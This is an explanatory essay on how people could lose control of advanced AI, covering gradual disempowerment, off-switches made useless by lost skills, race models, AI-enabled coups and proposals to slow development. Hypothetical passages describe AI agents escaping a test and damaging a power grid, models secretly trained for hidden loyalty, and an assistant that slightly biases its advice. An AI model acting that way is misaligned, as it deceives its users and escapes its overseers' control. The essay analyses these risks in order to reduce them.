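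Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the chance of disaster is at most one in a million. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, the proof only supports an overall limit of about 2 per cent on the chance of disaster. Lowering that limit much would require a better world model rather than a better proof. Permanent control also requires the model to stay accurate while a superintelligence keeps changing the world. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that such a change made the guarantee worthless and led to a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control for a century would be about 37 per cent.

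## How people could hand over control step by step

People could lose control of advanced AI by willingly handing over to it, one task at a time, the work that gives them influence over companies and governments. This process, called gradual disempowerment, doesn't require any AI system to misbehave, and there may be no moment at which anyone decides to give up control. Off-switches, monitors and proofs offer little protection against it, because they protect people from a system that does something its owners have forbidden.

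### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's labour, taxes and consent, so they have a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content even when nobody is campaigning for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

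In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Workers earn money from firms and spend it on what they want, and firms use that spending to decide what to produce. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would go to workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic and left people the more complex work around them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work too. The labour share stayed stable through a century of automation, which is evidence against their view. Their argument depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all mental work, which no earlier machine could do.

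People could lose influence without becoming poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages would stay the same. Workers could still buy what they bought before if prices held, but firms would have much less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if people could no longer meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

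Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments can ignore taxpayers more easily and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position, and automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The comparison shows only a tendency, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

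Culture has also depended on people, because ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later training data, and models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people, who found Sydney entertaining, did most of the spreading.

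Changes in one of these areas can speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against rules that would protect those workers. Even a remedy such as government support for people who have lost their wages can backfire, because the government gains economic leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

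Philosophers have separated several things that "disempowerment" could mean. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, for example by forcing them to work for the systems' own ends;
- incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build a good life, for example because AI systems have taken the resources they need for food and shelter;
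- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation, for example if people lived well on Earth while AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy.

A person can have power over others without dominating them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and to help their careers.

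The galaxy example shows that people could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Relative disempowerment is similar, since people lose their say while still living comfortably, which makes it harder to notice than hunger or forced labour.

Bales doubts that AI systems will seize power in ways that lead to the most radical of these outcomes. Forced labour, for example, would make sense only for systems strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work, and even those systems might do better by paying for it. But he mostly considers systems that seek power, and leaves aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together have a similar effect. His doubts about a takeover don't settle whether a gradual handover is likely, because that depends much more on what people choose to delegate.

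### Lost skills and the cost of going back

People may find it hard to take work back once they have stopped doing it. In November 2026, NDTV asked Stuart Russell about the loss of control that Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned of. Russell described an office worker who eventually loses his job after teaching an AI system to do it, a pattern that could repeat throughout companies, governments and universities. As people do less mental work, he said, their abilities will tend to waste away, which makes them more dependent on AI. He called this a vicious cycle that "leads only in one direction".

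Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with 58 of the company's customers, describes a mild version of this problem at a law firm. The firm said its junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn once AI wrote some of the first drafts, so it had junior and senior lawyers correct those drafts together. One firm's account can't show whether the juniors will become as good as their predecessors, but it does suggest that an employer who notices the cycle and is willing to pay for training can slow it.

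Lost skills can make an off-switch useless. In an invented example, a city's water company lets an AI system run its treatment works and pumps. The system does well, so the company doesn't replace its human operators when they retire. Years later, the off-switch still works perfectly, but the company would need 30 days to find and train a new crew, and the city's tanks hold only three days' supply. Switching the system off would leave the city without running water for 27 days.

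Now suppose the AI system develops a fault. The company can switch it off immediately, or it can leave it running while new operators train and switch it off after 30 days. Count the harm from a day without water as 1 and the harm from a day of faulty operation as h. Switching off immediately costs 27, while waiting costs 30h, so an immediate shutdown is better only if h is more than 0.9. In other words, the fault must be almost as bad as having no water at all. If restoring human operation takes R days and reserves last S days, with S no greater than R, the threshold is

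1 − S/R

The table shows how it could change as operators leave.

| Time since the handover | Days to restore human operation | Days of reserves | Fault that justifies immediate shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 3 | 3 | Any fault |
| 5 years | 10 | 3 | Over 70% as bad as no water |
| 15 years | 30 | 3 | Over 90% as bad |
| 15 years, with larger tanks | 30 | 15 | Over 50% as bad |

Nobody at the company decided to give up the off-switch. Each unfilled job saved money, and each year without a fault made the operators look less necessary. The company can still slowly correct a mild fault through training, provided the fault doesn't get worse and the system doesn't interfere with the training.

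This suggests a test of control that doesn't depend on how much work AI does. People keep control while they can notice a problem, agree to act, and cope with the disruption of reversing the arrangement. In the city, noticing might require a laboratory that tests the water without relying on the AI system's reports. The company, the council and the health regulator would then have to agree on what to do, possibly while the company's shareholders argued for waiting. Coping with the disruption would take bigger tanks or a standby crew that practises regularly. If people failed at any one of these, the faulty system would keep running.

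Delegating AI research to AI agents could be especially hard to reverse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents, and that the resulting damage to AI systems could be "hard to notice and costly to revert". If the agents damaged a company's safety research, the company might be relying on that same research to detect the damage.

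### How much people have delegated

Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its AI research and development it delegates to AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic puts 26 per cent of the work at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or above. None of the work measured had reached AL5.

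*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company drew up about 15,000 research tasks from internal July records. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, that could affect the result. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change in daily work, because a modest improvement could move many tasks from just below AL4 to just above it.

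METR worked with Anthropic from August to October and found that researchers there used the models mainly as assistants. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would lose much of its current speed by returning to unaided human research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

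Staff impressions are weaker evidence. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Supervising AI takes up a growing share of employees' time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on an October study by Anthropic, which found that by August agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. The Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) adds that, in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take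 more than half the working week. It cautions that the agents' hours measure computing and tool use, which may not correspond to useful work.

Anthropic relies on software to decide which records of agent activity people see. Its monitors flag about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, but only about 50 reach a human.

The same study found that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which employers stop developing skills that they expect AI to replace. Hiring fewer beginners now could leave fewer experienced people able to take the work back later. But Anthropic was also growing fast and reorganising its teams, so the study can't show that AI caused the whole decline.

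Outside the laboratories, delegation varies with the kind of user. In early 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* reported that 57 per cent of Claude use was collaborative, while in the other 43 per cent Claude performed the task directly. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* later reported that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. Businesses that build Claude into their software use it very differently from people who chat with it, so these figures don't establish a trend.

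Of the 58 firms in *Working with AI*, only two reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation. About two-thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, though ten had hired more. All 58 were Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more than most firms. Still, their answers suggest that a firm's workforce can shrink with few dismissals, much as it did at the invented water company.

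### When delegation leaves people in control

None of these figures measures loss of control, because control depends on who can change the arrangement, not on who does the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the terms. A firm that automated 90 per cent of its work but rehearsed a return to human operation every month could have more control than one that automated 30 per cent and had nobody left who understood that work.

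So far people also seem to make many of the more important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. But the distinction between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it can fade when managers have to choose between projects based on summaries they can't check.

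People have long delegated to companies and officials without losing their authority, even for tasks most of them couldn't do themselves, such as flying a plane. Delegation to AI need not be dangerous either, if people can replace the system they rely on and know enough to tell when they should. Voters can remove a government partly because its officials, soldiers and taxpayers might stop cooperating if it refused to leave. An AI contractor without competitors would face no similar pressure, even if a city had the legal right to end its contract. A second contractor would help if it used a different model.

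Owners would also keep their legal rights. Shareholders in a fully automated company could still collect the profits, sell their shares or vote to replace the management. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy through such ownership or through government payments. Shareholders' rights protect their control as long as courts enforce those rights and shareholders understand the business well enough to use them. These rights do much less for people who own nothing and lose their wages. If every citizen owned shares outright, people would depend less on the government than if they relied on payments it could cut, but they would still need the state to uphold their ownership.

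A more hopeful objection is that AI could make citizens stronger. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-written laws may become too complicated for people to understand, but a tenant's own assistant could read a thousand pages of housing rules overnight, find the clause that would raise her rent and help her organise the neighbours. For this to work, the assistant must put her interests above those of the company that sells it, and it must be able to compete with the systems that landlords and officials use. She also needs bargaining power of her own, such as a vote that counts or rent she can withhold, because even a perfectly aligned assistant can only help her use it.

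People may also resist long before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as political movements and changes in public attitudes. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the process is inevitable. But resistance works only if it is collective and early enough. Five of the 58 firms in Anthropic's interviews said they had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. At the water company, a strike could force the managers to negotiate in the first month, when they would still need the operators to take over if the system failed, but not fifteen years later, when there would be no operators left.

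## How competition for ownership affects controllability

A company that fears losing to a rival has less time to train standby staff, test a model or wait for approval. A contest over who will own superintelligence can therefore affect whether anyone ends up controlling it. Controllability also affects the contest, because superintelligence is worth much more to its owner if people can control it. The table combines the two questions from 2014.

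| | One owner or a few | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| People can control it | A small group directs most economic and military power. It might share the benefits or make itself impossible to remove. | No owner can dominate the rest, but they may fight, and any of them could do serious harm. |
| People cannot control it | The leading project loses control, and everyone suffers the consequences. | Several projects build systems they cannot control, and a careful project can't prevent a careless one's disaster. |

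*AI National Security Scenarios* lists three of these outcomes among the dangers of advanced AI: tyranny by a single unconstrained actor, war between competing AI powers, and a superintelligence that escapes control.

In the top row, it matters a great deal who owns the system. An elected government with working courts and a dictator could do very different things with the same obedient system. In the bottom row, ownership matters much less because the system doesn't take orders from anyone. Who built it might still matter somewhat, since the way they trained the system would influence what it pursued.

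Winning is also worth less in the bottom row. Suppose a government values beating its rival to superintelligence at 100, but benefits only if the system stays under control. Winning is then worth 90 if the government thinks control has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, but only 5 if it puts the chance at 5 per cent, and racing takes the same resources either way. The contenders keenest to race will therefore tend to be those most confident about control, some of whom will be confident because they have underestimated how hard control is.

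### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how teams that all want to avoid a disaster could still make one likely. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

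The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference because those teams finish too late. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

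Suppose µ and e both equal 1, and two teams compete without knowing their own or each other's capability. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51 per cent, which adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, to its expected payoff. But the cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its safety.

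Its rival has the same reason to cut, and both continue until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at a safety level of 0.5. The winner then causes a disaster half the time. With n teams, the level at which they stop is

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Each of the two teams ends up with an expected value of 0.25, though both would have had 0.5 if they had kept to complete safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the usual name for this kind of trap to the AI companies. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

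The next table gives the chance of disaster according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ equal to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. A team with four equal rivals has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of precautions and has less reason to take them. Lower enmity reduces the risk because a team that would accept a rival's success has less reason to take risks to beat it.

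Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. If teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't adjust their safety level to the size of their lead.

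The risk also depends on the technology. If µ is 2 instead of 1, skill matters more relative to cutting corners, so the two uninformed teams in the first column choose complete safety. At high values of µ, adding teams can even reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

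### What the model assumes

These percentages are not forecasts. Teams in the model choose their precautions once, can't respond to a warning such as a minor accident, and can't decline to build. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A company might be more careful about an accident that would bankrupt it but leave its competitors unharmed.

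The model also assumes that teams can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, but for superintelligence such safety might not exist at any speed. Suppose precautions work only half as well, so that a safety level of s gives a success rate of s/2. In the two-team example, the gain and the loss from cutting safety both halve, so the teams are no more careful than before. They still choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.

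Later models differ on whether a big enough danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is. This makes sense if each side is sure that the other will build anyway. Both would suffer the same disaster whoever built first, so only the prize affects their choice. The conclusion is much weaker if one side's restraint could persuade the other to slow down.

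*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a different result with a model in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold. The firms can race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners when there is no agreement, but once there is one, each side needs to see that the other is keeping to it.

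*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants developed AI less safely when they fell behind. An idealised game leaves out most of what a company would consider, including lawsuits and the opinions of its staff. But if the finding applies to companies, a safety policy that a company adopts while it is ahead may not last once it falls behind.

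*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks). If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of recklessly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 77 per cent. Few of those projects could afford to build a leading model, so there are far fewer real contenders. If there were five, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

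### Whether the winner would keep the prize

In the race model, a team that wins without a disaster gets the full benefit of its AI. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that no winner would if development continues on its current path, because AI increasingly absorbs power instead of granting it as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. A tool adds to what its user can do, whereas an autonomous system makes the decisions itself, and the people who depend on those decisions have to go along with them. In his view, the first builder of superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all, so the race would be self-defeating.

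Competition is part of the reason people can lose control of AI systems they own. For example, two armies might have equally capable AI systems, with one general approving every action and the other letting the system act as soon as it detects a threat. If the systems work a thousand times faster than people, the first general will usually act too late and will be under heavy pressure to stop requiring approval. Both generals would then keep their rank but make few of the decisions.

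Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 435* that he found the argument from the slow chief executive quite persuasive. So at least one person at a company in the race takes seriously the idea that nobody can win it.

Aguirre's claim is about the winner of a hasty race, and it wouldn't apply to a developer that had solved control before building superintelligence. He accepts that people might be able to build a controlled superintelligence out of formally verified systems, if they worked with extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. But he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies work today.

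Control of a superintelligence can be valuable even if it is temporary. A leader who expected to keep control for only six months might still use that time to arrest opponents, take over the courts and cancel an election, and the system's later escape would not undo those actions.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes what could go wrong if control succeeds. In the past, anyone seizing a country has needed many people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and police would remove the need for human cooperation.

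Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to himself before the army adopts it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and attack while everybody else had only weaker ones.

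In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked loss of control as the most worrying problem and concentration of power as the second. He thought loss of control was more likely than not if the race continued.

Kokotajlo also described a less dramatic way to gain power, through slight bias in an AI assistant's advice. Researchers had asked Claude to help someone choose between a better-paid job and one the person cared about more. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job when that job was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. The difference was not huge, and nothing he described shows that Anthropic intended it. But if 50 million voters relied on an assistant with a slight political bias, and the bias changed the votes of one in 200, 250,000 votes would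 change, enough to decide a close election.

Some of the people who hold this power say they are uneasy about it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei is troubled by how quickly and accidentally power has become concentrated in the AI industry, but his discomfort does not constrain him or whoever succeeds him.

Aguirre and Forethought's researchers disagree mainly about how long an owner's control would last, and both could be right. A comment about *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to supervise those systems while they did it. A coup that began in the top left of the table could therefore end in the bottom left.

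Better control shifts some of the danger from AI systems to their owners. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner of a controllable superintelligence would use it to seize power permanently.

| Chance that control works | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 6% | 86% |
| 80% | 20% | 24% | 44% |

In this calculation, improving control makes a human seizure of power four times as likely but roughly halves the overall chance of disaster. Work on control is still worthwhile unless the owner is almost certain to abuse it or tyranny would be much worse than losing control. Limits on owners also appear to become more valuable as control improves.

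Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some of these limits, such as agreements to share power, are possible only if people settle them before AI advances too far. Two equally matched rivals might each accept half the benefits because neither knows who will win, but a rival already 90 per cent sure of winning would have little reason to accept.

### Whether long-term worries protect present owners

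Some critics think talk of superintelligence helps the companies that talk about it. In March 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They objected that it focused on hypothetical risks and neglected what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. In their view, people and companies cause these harms, and describing AI as a powerful mind hides who is responsible.

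A company can also use worries about the long term to argue for rules that burden its competitors more than itself. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic called in the summer of 2026 for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. A crackdown would make stolen abilities harder to spread, but it would also protect Anthropic's business. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

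The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the criticism in survey experiments published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that the public can worry about both. However, the critics' complaint is largely about whom governments listen to, and the experiments don't show that a legislature has time for both issues.

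A better reply to the critics is that many of the same rules would serve both aims. Kokotajlo compares disclosing how a company trains its models to listing the ingredients on food. Outsiders could look for careless training that might produce a dangerous system, and for a bias or hidden loyalty that someone had deliberately added. Independent audits and whistleblower protections also help with both problems. An auditor who can't detect a model's secret aim can't tell whether it arose by accident or an employee planted it.

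The aims can still conflict. Strict secrecy around model weights makes theft harder but leaves outsiders more dependent on what the company tells them. Expensive licensing rules could drive out careless small developers but leave only two or three very large ones. The critics' suspicion is most useful in cases like these, where a safety measure gives current owners more power without giving anyone a new way to check how they use it.

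### Proposals to merge, spread, slow or stop development

Proposals for managing the race differ in how they would affect ownership and controllability.

| Proposal | Effect on who controls AI | Effect on whether people can control it |
|---|---|---|
| One central project | Concentrates power in its leaders | Reduces the pressure to hurry, if no serious rival stays outside |
| Open weights | Spreads power to anyone with enough computers | Lets outsiders study models but makes recall impossible |
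| Deterrence between states | Makes it harder for one state to pull far ahead | May gain time, at the risk of war |
| Delay to 2040 | Spreads similar abilities across companies and countries | Gains about a decade for research |
| Prohibition | Leaves existing AI with its present owners | Avoids the problem for as long as the ban holds |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Changes little by itself | Prepares the means to slow down |

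Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. In their model, merging five hostile, uninformed teams into two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent, and a single team would have no rivals and so no reason to skimp on safety. But the leaders of a single project would also have no competitor to restrain them. The United States and China are unlikely to join the same project, and if each built its own, two very powerful teams would still be racing.

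Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* treats publishing model weights as a counterweight to concentrated power, but one that would need strong defences against misuse. Publishing weights also spreads power less than it seems to, because a company with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than a university can.

The best-known deterrence proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. A state that saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from seeking dominance. thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that strong enough AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence, which gives a worried state a reason to strike early.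 States would also have to recognise a dangerous project in time, and a software breakthrough may be invisible from outside. Even if deterrence worked, it would only postpone the problem of control.

The most detailed plan for a delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which its authors call a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, says that the course they avoid leads either to the end of the world or to permanent rule by a technological oligarchy. The plan has four parts:

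- governments forbid rapid, automated self-improvement, so that AI advances at a more ordinary pace;
- developers publish how they train their models, or "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*;
- companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that nobody builds an overwhelming lead;
- each side can destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal collapses.

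The delay itself creates a danger, because computing power that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. If the agreement then broke down, the countries would race far faster than if they had never stopped. The paper therefore suggests kill switches that the rival controls, or building new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's new computers without attacking its territory.

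Kokotajlo thinks countries could check compliance because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that are easy to declare. The plan would be less effective against a small group that discovered a much cheaper way to build superintelligence. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. These figures imply about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the plan is adopted and avoids total catastrophe.

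Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* goes further and proposes banning both superintelligence and general human-level AI, and building more limited tools instead. Aguirre thinks no country could keep the power these systems would bring, so countries would give up very little by accepting a ban. But a government that disagreed with him would see a large reward for cheating. A ban would also need inspectors with authority over the world's largest data centres, and somebody would have to oversee the inspectors.

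Kokotajlo sympathizes with what he calls Plan S, for "shut it all down", and considers it much more reasonable than racing. He objects that a new president might abandon the ban before anyone had made progress on control. Under his plan for 2040, research continues, so the agreement doesn't have to last forever. But a ban avoids the upheaval he accepts in his plan, in which only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

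The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

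Endorsing the letter did not commit either company to slowing down. The endorsements are still useful evidence, because people whose income depends on AI progress were saying that they might need to restrain it and currently lacked the means. If governments developed good ways to check what happens in data centres, the same methods could support a short pause, the plan for 2040 or a ban.

### What governments have agreed

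In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety wrote a letter calling on all the leading developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. The request had no legal force, and the White House accord that six companies signed later that month was also voluntary.

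The United States and China announced their own arrangement on 25 and 26 September, after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They agreed to hold talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November.

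If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack by the American government. A quick, credible warning through the incident channel could keep this from leading to war. But the warning would not help recover control of the agents, and a government might hesitate to give one if it revealed a secret project.

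The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside a summit on 18 and 19 November. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", both of which bear directly on controllability. He also said that the countries would keep competing for supremacy in AI. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

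These announced terms don't limit how fast either country may develop AI or let either inspect the other's data centres. The plan for 2040 depends on both speed limits and inspections. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would set the United States back less than it seems, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress and would slow down too. If he is wrong, the United States would give up part of its lead, which Trump has said he doesn't want to do.
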